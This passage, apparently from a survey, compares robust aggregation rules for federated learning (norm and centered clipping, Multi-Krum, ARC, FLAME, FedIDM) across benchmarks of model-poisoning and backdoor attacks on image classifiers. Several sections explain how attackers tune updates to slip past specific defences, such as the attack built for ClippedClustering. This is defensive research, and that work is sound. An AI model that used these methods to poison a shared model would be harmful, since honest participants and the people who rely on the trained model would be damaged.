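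On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients, 40% of the data sorted and two to four attackers, clipping and the truncated-quadratic rule were closer in accuracy. They differed by at most half a point under Mimic, and clipping led by 1.6 points under ALIE with four attackers. Under bit-flipping, clipping's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.8% as attackers increased from two to four, while the truncated-quadratic rule stayed between 67% and 69%. Inner product manipulation hurt clipping most, with accuracy of 11% to 42%, compared with 68% to 72% for the truncated-quadratic rule. The truncated-quadratic rule also did best when attackers used all six attacks at once.

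Wang and colleagues did not include plain averaging, so their results show which of the two rules works better under attack, but not whether the server needed either one.

### Why noise spares clipping and bit-flipping does not

Clipping easily withstands Gaussian noise, even though the noise is far outside the honest spread. The bias formula suggests that this is because random vectors in a model with many parameters are almost at right angles to one another, so their pulls largely cancel after clipping. For five attackers, the factor that measures coordination is about $1/\sqrt5=0.45$, compared with 1 if all five push the same way. With 25% attackers, this reduces the squared error from 0.5 to about 0.07 times the honest variance. The noise also points in a new direction each round, so the errors do not build up. To exploit clipping, an attack must push in a consistent direction, as inner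 product manipulation does.

Bit-flipping is harder to explain, since a flipped update is no longer than the honest update it replaces. The way the data were divided may be responsible. If the five attackers hold neighbouring blocks of the sorted data, they have all the sorted examples of two digits. Together with their quarter of the evenly spread half, that gives them 62.5% of all examples of those digits, so their updates would harm the model's recognition of the digits more than honest updates improve it. As the model got worse at those digits, the attackers' updates would become longer. The truncated-quadratic rule could then drop them, while clipping would only shorten them to the threshold.

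For CIFAR-10 with four attackers, the same calculation gives 49.6% against 50.4%. These shares are nearly equal, which fits the gradual decline there. This explanation would not apply if the attackers' data were instead spread over all the digits.

### FedTether under three attacks

Al-Masri tested FedTether on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them attackers, a Dirichlet α of 0.3 and 25 rounds of training. The figures are final accuracies in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

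| Rule | ALIE | Sign-flipping | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| FedTether, fixed sharpness | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 |

Under Gaussian noise, FedTether, the geometric median and Multi-Krum perform almost equally. The malicious updates are so far from the honest ones that it makes no difference whether the server excludes them or reduces their weight to almost nothing. The trimmed mean seems to have failed because of its settings. The server probably removed fewer than three values at each end of every coordinate, since removing three would have left no value outside the honest range.

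The rules differ mainly in the ALIE column, but plain averaging already scores 68.1% there, so FedTether's advantage over Multi-Krum comes mostly from accuracy lost through Multi-Krum's own filtering. ALIE updates lie close to the centre and to one another, so Multi-Krum gives them good scores and removes honest clients with unusual data instead. Al-Masri gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, but with four attackers its accuracy still fell to 14.8%, compared with 56.6% for FedTether.

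A larger test, with 50 clients, 15 of them attackers, and 20 clients selected per round, gave similar results. Under the ALIE attack, accuracy was 61.2% with plain averaging, 60.1% with FedTether, 51.0% with the trimmed mean, 44.4% with the median and 22.5% with Multi-Krum.

FedTether's five-point lead over plain averaging under sign-flipping is uncertain because plain averaging varied by 10.7 points between seeds. The clearest evidence that the dead zone helps comes from the ALIE attack, where FedTether beat the geometric median by 7.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 10 points. The geometric median has no dead zone, so it always reduces the weight of distant clients, whether or not they are honest.

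These results are evidence that FedTether works against crude faults and one mild stealthy attack. Al-Masri's version of ALIE is weaker than the original because the attackers do not coordinate, observe other updates or adjust to the defence. The tests also leave out norm clipping and centered clipping, the most common forms of rescaling, so they cannot show whether FedTether improves on them.

### The FLPoison benchmark

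Norm clipping does appear in FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and two levels of data inequality, which makes 2,040 settings. Seven of the attacks alter data, most of them to plant backdoors. The other eight aim to ruin accuracy. Five of these are attacks already described: Gaussian noise, sign-flipping, ALIE, inner product manipulation and Mimic. The remaining three adjust their strength to avoid detection:

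- The Fang attack pushes each parameter against the direction in which it would otherwise move, as hard as it can while Krum still selects the result.
- Min-Max moves as far from the honest mean as it can without being farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- Min-Sum uses the same idea but limits the sum of squared distances to all the honest updates.

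The table gives average accuracy under these attacks, in percent. In single-step training, clients send an update after one gradient step. In the last two columns, they train for five local epochs before sending an update. Non-IID data have a Dirichlet α of 0.5. DnC ("divide and conquer") is an exclusion rule that finds the direction in which updates vary most and discards the clients farthest along it.

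| Rule | MNIST, single step, IID | MNIST, single step, non-IID | CIFAR-10, single step, IID | CIFAR-10, single step, non-IID | CIFAR-10, five epochs, IID | CIFAR-10, five epochs, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Norm clipping | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| Centered clipping | 73.2 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 54.3 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
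| Geometric median | 66.2 | 45.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

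In single-step training on CIFAR-10, norm clipping loses only 2.3 points of accuracy when the data become non-IID, while Multi-Krum loses 21 and DnC 23. This is the benchmark's best evidence that rescaling works better when clients are unusual. But with five local epochs, most of the difference disappears. Multi-Krum loses only two points and ends up more accurate than norm clipping, and DnC does better still. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several local steps make the statistics of the updates more stable. An update from a single batch is noisy, which adds to the differences between clients and makes a rule more likely to exclude the wrong ones.

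Centered clipping does no better than plain averaging on non-IID MNIST data in single-step training. The MNIST tests have 24 attackers among 50 clients, close to the point where any rule that relies on an honest majority must fail. Training for five local epochs raises centered clipping's accuracy to 62.4% on the same data, compared with 56.5% for plain averaging. FLTrust, which needs no honest majority, reaches 90.8% there, but the benchmark gives it a considerable advantage: a server dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data.

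The averages combine high-magnitude and stealthy attacks, so a rule that stops one kind completely but fails against the other can look mediocre against both. They also appear to include the run without an attack, since the benchmark's averages by attack and by defence agree best when that run is counted. If so, accuracy under attack is a little lower than the table's averages.

Tuning may also have affected the ranking. Zhang and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers, but gave some exclusion rules a lower learning rate on non-IID data because those rules converged slowly. Andrew and colleagues found that suitable clipping thresholds differ several hundredfold between tasks, so a norm-clipping threshold taken from another paper could easily be wrong in these experiments.

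#### Unequal data make stealthy attacks stronger

FLPoison's average results for each attack show how much attackers gain when honest clients' data differ. In single-step training on MNIST, average accuracy over all the defences fell from 87.2% with IID data to 27.6% with non-IID data under the Min-Max attack, and from 88.7% to 31.6% under ALIE. Without an attack, it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%.

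The drop occurs because Min-Max lets a malicious update be as far from any honest update as the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A single hospital with rare data therefore increases the permitted distance for every attacker. ALIE measures its shift in standard deviations of the honest updates, so the shift also grows when those updates vary more. Gaussian noise does not depend on this variation, and in the same tests it did slightly less damage with non-IID data (66.2%) than with IID data (58.0%).

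### The same attack at different strengths

Ergisi and colleagues tested inner product manipulation at two scales. The small version reverses the honest mean and multiplies it by at most 0.1, and the large version multiplies it by up to 100. In each case the attackers searched for the strength that moved the server's aggregate farthest from the honest mean. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three attackers, α = 0.1, ten local steps and momentum. As before, every rule runs after nearest neighbor mixing except plain averaging and PRODIGY, which gives zero weight to its lowest-scoring clients.

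| Rule | ALIE | Inner product, small | Inner product, large | Label-flipping | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23.6 | 68.5 | 10.0 | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Centered clipping | 25.5 | 65.9 | 36.5 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| Geometric median | 12.1 | 59.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 51.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 15.9 | 59.2 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 58.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.3 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 59.2 |
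| Krum | 18.8 | 59.3 | 63.0 | 52.3 | 39.6 |
| PRODIGY | 57.2 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 57.9 | 46.7 |

Centered clipping beats the other mixed rules by more than six points under the small attack but trails them by at least 26 under the large one. Plain averaging does even better under the small attack but is useless under the large one. Clipping therefore responds to larger attacks like a weaker version of averaging, roughly as its formula implies. Tests on FEMNIST with 20 clients and three seeds show the same pattern. Without momentum, clipping reached 77.5% accuracy under the small attack, compared with 71.6% for the median, and 5.6% under the large one, compared with 80.5% for the median.

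The clipping radius probably explains much of the failure. Ergisi and colleagues fixed it at 10 and took three clipping steps. Three attackers among ten clients can then push the aggregate 3 units per step, but only about 4.2 units in total after three steps, because the honest clients pull it part of the way back. If the honest mean is shorter than that total, the attackers can reverse the model's direction. Clients send the sum of their gradients over all local steps, so updates after a single step are much shorter, and the same radius should protect the server even less. With one local step, accuracy with clipping under the large attack fell from 36.5% to 10.0%.

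Under ALIE, clipping was the best of the established rules, but the model was still ruined, with an accuracy of only 25.5%. PRODIGY, which uses exclusion, reached 57.2%. It lowers a client's score when that client's nearest neighbours are suspiciously similar to one another, so colluding attackers who all send the same vector stand out even when they are close to the honest mean. Exclusion that relies on something other than distance can therefore stop a stealthy attack. Attackers might evade PRODIGY by sending vectors that are less alike, and Ergisi and colleagues leave such optimised attacks to future work.

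Under sign-flipping with momentum, plain averaging had the highest accuracy of any rule, at 64.0%. Its accuracy fell to 10.0% when momentum was removed, while centered clipping reached 65.9%. Ergisi and colleagues also found that, with data this unequal, an honest update could be closer to a flipped update than to another honest one. Rules based on distance can therefore discard honest clients and keep attackers, whereas plain averaging discards no clients.

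### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure inequality between clients' data in different ways, so the table uses a common scale, the chance that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class. This chance is 10% for IID data with ten classes. The figures for Dirichlet splits are approximate.

| Test | Clients | Attackers | Chance of a shared class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | 20 | 25–35% | 33–54% |
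| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 8–16% | 23% |
| Al-Masri, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST, non-IID | 50 | 48% | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 20 | 20% | 25% |
| Ergisi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30% | 55% |

Inequality alone does not explain the results for ALIE. The attack barely harmed plain averaging in Al-Masri's test but ruined its accuracy in the test by Ergisi and colleagues. In FLPoison, it reduced accuracy, averaged over all the defences, from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10.

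The size of the shift explains much of this. The original formula chooses the largest shift $z$, in standard deviations, for which

$$\Phi(z)<\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers. For FLPoison's 24 attackers among 50 clients, this gives $z=1.43$. For its 4 attackers among 20, it gives only 0.16. Zhang and colleagues also blame the small value of $z$ for the weak attack on CIFAR-10.

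With three attackers among ten clients, as in the other two studies, the formula gives a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a plain average by only 0.05 standard deviations per round. Ergisi and colleagues let the attackers search for shifts of up to two standard deviations, enough to move the average by 0.6. ALIE results from different papers are therefore no more comparable than those for inner product manipulation.

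Multi-Krum's results differ just as much. It scored 38.7% under ALIE in Al-Masri's test but averaged 71.5% in FLPoison on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with five local epochs. The FLPoison test had a smaller share of attackers, somewhat more equal data, and 500 training rounds instead of 25. Its version of ALIE was also very weak on this dataset. No study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

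Having more clients does not seem to make clipping reliable. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) used 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were attackers. Several defences were competitive when attackers were few, but centered clipping and the geometric median got much worse as the share of attackers grew. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients sending reversed gradients and very unequal data (an 81% chance of a shared class), training diverged under both rules. The best older defence reached 56.2% accuracy, and the paper's own method, FedLAW, reached 59.4%. FedLAW learns a weight for each client along with the model and sets a fixed number of weights to zero, so it combines reweighting with exclusion.

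The way clients' data differ can matter as well as how much they differ. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences against Min-Max on CIFAR-10, none of them norm clipping or centered clipping. All nine kept high accuracy with IID data. One, AGSD, failed when each client had only two classes and when clients had very different amounts of data, but not under all the other splits. Dang and colleagues recommend that studies report both how they divided the data and a numerical measure of the resulting inequality. Most of these papers give a single α or sorted share, which does not show whether a few clients stand out or all are equally unusual.

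Despite these differences, tests of centered clipping give consistent results for large attacks that keep the same direction. Clipping fails against these attacks when its threshold is large compared with honest updates, and rules that discard the malicious updates or reduce their weight further usually do much better. Results for stealthy attacks are less consistent. Clipping often does slightly better than distance-based exclusion, but a stealthy attack strong enough to ruin plain averaging usually ruins clipping too.

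## Experiments that combine clipping with exclusion

Clipping limits how far one update can move the model, but leaves every attacker some influence. Exclusion can remove an attacker completely, but only if the defence identifies the right client, so several defences combine the two.

Clipping updates before filtering them protects the filter from very long ones. This matters most for filters that compare only directions, because an update can point roughly the right way and still be a hundred times too long. If the server filters first, clipping limits the length of any update the filter missed.

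Clipping does not change an update's direction, so a filter based on angles keeps the same updates whether clipping comes before or after it. The order does matter for filters based on distance. In the five-update example, clipping E from length 10 to length 2 reduces its distance to the nearest honest update from 10.2 to 2.8. Clipping first therefore makes E harder to detect, but reduces the harm it would do if it passed the filter.

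### Nearest neighbor mixing

The most thorough tests of clipping before exclusion use nearest neighbor mixing (NNM), which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. Each average leaves out the $f$ most distant updates, so mixing is a mild form of exclusion.

With the five updates and $f=1$, the four nearest to each honest update are A, B, C and D, so the server replaces all four honest updates with their mean, (0.75, 0.5). It replaces E with the average of E and three honest updates, about (−2, 0.6). The coordinate-wise median of the five averages is (0.75, 0.5), the same as the honest mean. Without mixing, the median was (1, 0) and lost everything D contributed.

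If E sends (0, −1.9) instead, mixing increases the error. E is now closer to B and C than D is, so three of the five averages include E and leave out D. The median of the averages is (0.75, −0.475), which is 0.98 from the honest mean, compared with 0.56 for the median without mixing.

### Adaptive robust clipping

Experimenters had often clipped updates at a fixed length before applying a robust rule, with mixed results. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, explained why a fixed length is unreliable and proposed adaptive robust clipping (ARC), which takes the threshold from the updates themselves. The paper later appeared as *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*. In each round the server does the following:

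1. It sorts the updates by length.
2. It computes $k=\left\lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n-f)\right\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. It shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest and leaves the others alone.
4. It passes all $n$ updates to the robust rule.

With 17 clients, one of them an attacker, $2\cdot\frac{1}{17}\cdot 16=1.88$, which rounds down to $k=1$, so the server shortens only the longest update. With 15 clients, three of them attackers, it shortens the four longest, and with 17 clients, seven of them attackers, it shortens the eight longest. The only parameter to set is $f$, which the robust rule already requires.

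The server always treats the $k$ longest updates as suspicious, whoever sent them. In the five-update example, it shortens E from 10 to 2, the length of D. If E is (0, −1.9) instead, D is the longest, so the server shortens D to 1.9 and leaves the attacker's update unchanged. D is shortened only slightly because another update is almost as long. An honest update that is much longer than all the others is shortened much more. If four hospitals send (1, 0) and the rare-disease hospital sends (0, 10), ARC reduces that update to (0, 1), a tenth of its length. If a second hospital had also sent an update of length 10, neither would have been shortened.

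#### Why a fixed threshold breaks the guarantee

Let $F$ be an (f, κ)-robust rule, meaning that its squared error is at most κ times the honest variance. Suppose the server clips updates to a fixed length $C$ before applying $F$, and all $n-f$ honest clients send the same vector $x$, of length $2C$. The honest variance is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly $x$. But clipping turns every honest update into $x/2$. These are again identical, so $F$ returns $x/2$, and the error has length $C$. The combination is therefore not (f, κ)-robust for any finite κ.

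With ARC, the threshold would be $2C$ in this case. Since $k$ is always smaller than $n-f$, at least one honest update keeps its full length, and if all honest updates are equally long, none of them changes.

Allouah and colleagues prove that ARC turns an (f, κ)-robust rule into one with

$$\kappa_{\text{ARC}}=\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f}\ \le\ 3\kappa .$$

The proof splits the error into the distance from the rule's output to the mean of the clipped honest updates and the distance from that mean to the original honest mean. Clipping increases the second distance but brings the honest updates closer together, which reduces the first. The extra term is a limit on the ratio of clipped to unclipped honest updates. The last step, to $3\kappa$, uses $\kappa \ge f/(n-2f)$.

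For the trimmed mean, both medians and Multi-Krum after mixing, the paper gives

$$\kappa\le\frac{8f}{n-f}+\frac{8f\,(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2} .$$

With 17 clients and one attacker, this limit is 1.07, and ARC raises it to 1.20. The theorem therefore shows that adaptive clipping does little harm in the worst case, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit.

#### The limit on the output's length

The benefit comes from a different property. With ARC, the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest update:

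$$\|F(\text{ARC}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n))\|\le\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\Delta_i\| .$$

When there are attackers, $k$ is at least $f$, so at least $f+1$ updates are at least as long as the threshold, and at least one of them must come from an honest client. No clipped update is longer than the threshold, and a robust rule can always shorten its output to the length of its longest input without weakening its guarantee.

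Ordinary robust rules lack this property. If two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and an attacker sends (1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is 41% longer than either honest update. Mixing the updates first gives (0.5, 1), which is still 12% longer.

An overlong step can move the model to where the loss is steeper. Honest gradients there are longer and differ more, so attackers can distort the next update more. ARC limits this feedback, so the longest honest gradient can grow by a factor of at most $1+\gamma L$ per round, where $\gamma$ is the server's step size and $L$ bounds how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the honest gradients start short and the steps are small enough, the gradients stay below a known limit throughout training.

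Earlier proofs show that when the variance among honest clients' gradients can grow as $G^2+B^2\|\nabla\mathcal L_H\|^2$, no method can guarantee a bounded error for every starting model unless attackers make up less than $1/(2+B^2)$ of the clients. ARC raises this limit to one half when the starting model is good.

The constants are too large for this result to explain experiments with a few clients. At $B=1$, the old limit on the share of attackers is one third. For larger shares, the theorem's bound is at least $320\,G^2$, which is finite but useless in practice. For smaller shares, the theorem guarantees an improvement over the older lower bound only if the share is less than one part in 2,560 below one third, which requires more than 2,560 clients.

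### What adaptive clipping adds to mixing

Allouah and colleagues tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and one attacker. Clients sent a running average of single-step gradients for 2,000 rounds. The attacks were sign-flipping, label-flipping, Mimic, ALIE and inner product manipulation. For the last two, the attacker searched in every round for the strength that moved the aggregate farthest from the honest mean. The table shows percent accuracy under the most damaging of the five attacks, averaged over five seeds. Every rule runs after mixing, with or without ARC.

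| Rule after mixing | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |
| Plain averaging, no attackers | 76.5 | – | 70.0 | – |

At α = 0.075, ARC raises accuracy by 44 points with the geometric median and by about 20 with the trimmed mean, although the server shortens only one update per round. These gains are far larger than the variation between seeds. Only the clipping differs between the columns, so the comparison isolates its effect unusually well. The paper did not test ARC without mixing.

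One attacker among 17 clients probably does so much damage without clipping because mixing leaves out only the most distant update. When each client has images from only a few classes, that update often comes from an honest client, so the attacker's update remains in most of the averages. ARC then limits the malicious update's length.

The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best round of each training run, which a server without test data could not identify. Accuracy with ARC also remains 7 to 10 points below the attack-free result at both settings. Part of that gap may come from mixing or shortening honest updates, but no experiment ran ARC without an attacker to check this. Allouah and colleagues write that adding ARC has no downside. This is true of the order of the worst-case guarantee, but they did not test how ARC affects accuracy for honest clients with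 rare data.

In tests on MNIST with ten honest clients, ARC made little difference to accuracy at α = 0.5 with up to three attackers. With seven attackers, the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed above 80% with ARC and fell below 40% without it. ARC also helped when the data were more unequal. With one attacker and α = 0.1, it raised accuracy from below 65% to just under 98%. When each client held a consecutive block of the data sorted by digit, it raised accuracy from about 15% to above 85%.

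#### Fixed thresholds under two attacks

The same paper compared ARC with clipping at a fixed threshold of 2 on MNIST sorted by digit, with ten honest clients and three attackers. With mixing and a trimmed mean, the fixed threshold worked well against sign-flipping but failed completely against label-flipping.

The lengths of the honest updates probably explain the difference. Under label-flipping on very unequal data, honest gradients grew during training as the attack damaged the model. A threshold of 2 then removed most of the correction in the honest updates. ARC's threshold rises with the length of the honest updates, so it preserved more of that correction.

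Choosing a better threshold in advance would not solve this. Further tests with 15 clients compared thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. At α = 0.1, a threshold of 2 was best with three attackers, but its worst-case accuracy fell below 50% with four. On the sorted data, 20 was better than 2, and with three attackers, worst-case accuracy was 25% with a threshold of 2, compared with 75% with ARC.

#### Dependence on the starting model

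To test how the starting model affects ARC's benefit, Allouah and colleagues multiplied the usual initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5. On the sorted MNIST data with one attacker, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 points at factor 1. The gain was noticeably smaller at factor 4 and disappeared at factor 5, where accuracy was around 10% with or without clipping.

This fits the theory, but plain averaging also failed at factor 5, even without an attacker. The experiment therefore shows that ARC needs a model that can be trained, but is weaker evidence that a poor start specifically removes ARC's protection. A server can usually choose a sensible starting model, so this condition is easier to meet than knowing $f$.

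### Clipping with a filter on direction

Earlier systems combined clipping with filters that compare the directions of updates. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) started from a rule called Clustering. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, splits the clients into two groups with similar directions and averages the larger group. The grouping doesn't depend on the length of the updates, so attackers can enlarge theirs without changing it.

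The proposed remedy, ClippedClustering, first clips every update at the median length of all updates received since training began. Honest updates usually become shorter over time, so this threshold is likely to be high relative to their length late in training.

The study compared eight rules using 20 clients, five of them attackers. Clustering and ClippedClustering differ only in clipping, so comparing them isolates its effect. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, first without clipping and then with it. The non-IID data have α = 0.1.

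| Attack | One local step, IID | 50 local steps, IID | One local step, non-IID | 50 local steps, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 / 81.6 | 80.2 / 79.7 | 79.4 / 76.8 | 61.5 / 62.5 |
| Inner product, scale 0.5 | 79.6 / 80.3 | 77.7 / 78.8 | 77.5 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 53.3 |
| Inner product, scale 100 | 10.0 / 81.3 | 10.0 / 78.4 | 10.0 / 20.1 | 10.0 / 31.2 |
| Sign-flipping | 61.9 / 77.9 | 10.0 / 78.0 | 24.8 / 52.4 | 10.2 / 24.3 |
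| Label-flipping | 76.4 / 79.2 | 75.6 / 63.1 | 66.4 / 64.5 | 49.4 / 50.8 |
| ALIE | 77.5 / 10.0 | 78.1 / 77.7 | 10.0 / 16.8 | 58.7 / 56.5 |
| Random noise | 10.0 / 73.9 | 10.0 / 78.8 | 10.0 / 20.3 | 10.0 / 48.6 |

When the data is IID, clipping raises accuracy from complete failure to nearly normal under the large inner product attack and random noise. It helps much less with non-IID data, because the directions of honest updates differ too much for the grouping to be reliable. Clipping then limits the length of the malicious updates that the filter misses, but five attackers whose updates point in the same direction can still ruin the model.

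The fall from 77.5% to 10.0% under ALIE is harder to explain. Clipping does not change how a given set of updates is grouped, so it can affect only the average and, through it, later training. ALIE updates tend to be shorter than honest ones, so clipping may shorten mostly honest updates and increase the attackers' relative influence whenever the filter misses them. ClippedClustering learned successfully under ALIE when each client used its whole dataset for every step, which removes the random noise from honest updates.

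Chance may also have affected the results, since the study does not report how much they vary over repeated runs. In single-step training on non-IID data, with otherwise the same settings, centered clipping scored 53.4% without an attacker and 80.2% under the small inner product attack. An attack should not improve accuracy by 27 points, so single figures from this study may be unreliable.

In single-step training on the non-IID data without attackers, three older rules fell far below plain averaging's 81.2% accuracy. Krum and the coordinate-wise median reached 10.0%, and the geometric median reached 17.1%. The trimmed mean reached 81.0%, but on MNIST its attack-free results match plain averaging to two decimals in every setting, so the server probably trimmed nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues found smaller losses, of 9 to 18 points, for Krum and the two medians on unequally distributed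 digits.

#### An attack designed for ClippedClustering

Li and colleagues also attacked their own defence. The attackers know all the honest updates and run the clustering on them in advance. They then choose the direction that differs most from the honest mean but still places their updates in the larger group, and scale those updates to exactly the clipping threshold. As a result, the server neither clips nor excludes them.

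With IID data and one local step, the defence withstood this attack when up to 15% of clients were malicious, but training became unstable above 25%. With non-IID data, training diverged at 15%. The defence tolerated more malicious clients with fifty local steps on IID data, probably because honest updates then pointed in almost the same direction, which left attackers little room to deviate. Clipping and exclusion therefore compensate for each other's obvious weakness, but an attacker who knows about both can craft updates that satisfy both.

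### Filtering before clipping

*FLAME* (USENIX Security 2022) filters updates before clipping them. The server compares the directions of the updates and looks for one dense group containing more than half of the clients. It discards every update outside this group, clips the rest at the median length and adds random noise to the aggregate. The server computes the median over all updates, including the discarded ones, so the median stays within the range of honest lengths even if the filter removes the wrong clients. The noise grows in proportion to this median and is meant to erase whatever remains of a backdoor.

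In one test, the task was to detect intrusions in the network traffic of household devices, and 40 of the 100 clients were attackers. For each noise level, the table shows the backdoor's success rate and the accuracy on the ordinary task, both as percentages.

| Noise level | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
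| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

At the lowest noise level tested, the filter removes the backdoor, and clipping restores ordinary accuracy from 80.5% to 100%. Clipping therefore improves accuracy here but doesn't stop an attack that the filter missed. *FLAME* presents these results as evidence that clipping also reduces the noise needed to remove the backdoor, but the filter already removes it at the lowest noise level. No run combines clipping and noise without the filter, so the value of clipping alone is unknown.

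In another test, which comes closer to that case, 80 of the 200 clients were attackers. They poisoned between 5% and 20% of their training data, in varying amounts, so that their updates filled the gap between honest and malicious ones. The reported detection rates imply that the filter kept all 80 attackers and rejected about 80 of the 120 honest clients. The backdoor worked every time with the filter alone but never after clipping and noise were added, even though the filter still missed nearly all the attackers. The result shows that clipping and noise together can make up for a failed filter, but not how much each contributed.

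The filter can discard almost half of the clients in any round, so it may also exclude honest clients with unusual data. On CIFAR-10, *FLAME* reports that ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0% as the data became completely separated by class, while the filter stopped recognising the attackers. That test covered only one round near the end of training. A model that has already learned all ten classes loses little accuracy if the server ignores some clients once, so the test gives almost no evidence of how much accuracy would fall if the server ignored them throughout training.

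### A recent system with a clean reference

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *FedIDM*, use a more elaborate sequence of filters and rescaling. Clients first send the server small synthetic datasets that summarise their own data. The server corrects suspicious labels, trains on the result and uses its own update as a reference. In the later rounds it:

- blends each client's update with recent global updates and discards it if the result points away from the reference;
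- groups the remaining updates by how well they agree with the reference and keeps one from each group;
- gives every update it has kept the median length;
- discards those that produce the highest loss on the synthetic data, and averages the rest.

Like FLTrust's rescaling, the third step lengthens short updates, including stealthy ones that pass the direction test. The median covers only updates that passed this test, so it is less protected than FLAME's median if attackers make up a large share of those updates.

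The CIFAR-10 test had 250 clients, with 50 selected per round, and α = 0.5. In half of the rounds, attackers controlled half of the selected clients. *FedIDM* reached about 86% accuracy under ALIE and two attacks that adjust their strength to the defence. FLTrust, which also uses its own reference, reached between 24% and 66%, and Multi-Krum reached no more than 12%. FLTrust is the more informative comparison because Multi-Krum depends on an honest majority, which the attacked rounds lacked.

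Yang and colleagues tested the defence with either the synthetic data generation or the whole robust aggregation stage switched off. In both cases, it failed against one of the adaptive attacks. They did not remove the rescaling step on its own, so its contribution is unknown, and the strong result could come almost entirely from the reference and the two filters that use it.

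## Experiments with backdoor attacks

A backdoor only has to change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs, whereas an attack on accuracy has to damage the whole model. A small change to the parameters can be enough to plant a backdoor, which makes backdoors a hard test for any rule that rescales or excludes updates based on their size.

### One large update and many small ones

Suppose 30 clients, one of them an attacker, take part in each round, and the model has nearly converged, so honest updates are short. The server divides each update by 30, so the attacker must send an update of length 30 to move the global model by a distance of 1. If the server clips updates at length 3, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round.

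An attacker who takes part again can add another 0.1. Whether these steps add up depends on how much of the backdoor honest training removes in between. As a rough model, let $b_t$ be the distance the attacker has moved the model by round $t$, and let honest training remove a fraction $r$ of it per round. With threshold $M$, $n$ clients and one attacker in every round,

$$b_{t+1}=(1-r)\,b_t+\frac{M}{n},$$

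and $b$ settles at $M/(nr)$. The table assumes that $M/n=0.1$ and that the backdoor works once $b$ reaches 1.

| Backdoor removed per round | Attacker takes part | Highest $b$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Every round | 0.5 | Never works |
| 2% | Every round | 5 | Works after 12 rounds |
| 2% | Every tenth round | 0.55 | Never works |
| 0.2% | Every tenth round | 5 | Works after 12 attacks, in about 110 rounds |

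The server can lower $M$, but it has little control over how often attackers take part or how quickly honest training removes the backdoor. That speed depends mainly on whether honest clients have examples similar to the backdoor's inputs.

### Clipping with few attackers

Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model classify sevens as ones only when selected people had written them. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens written by the same people.

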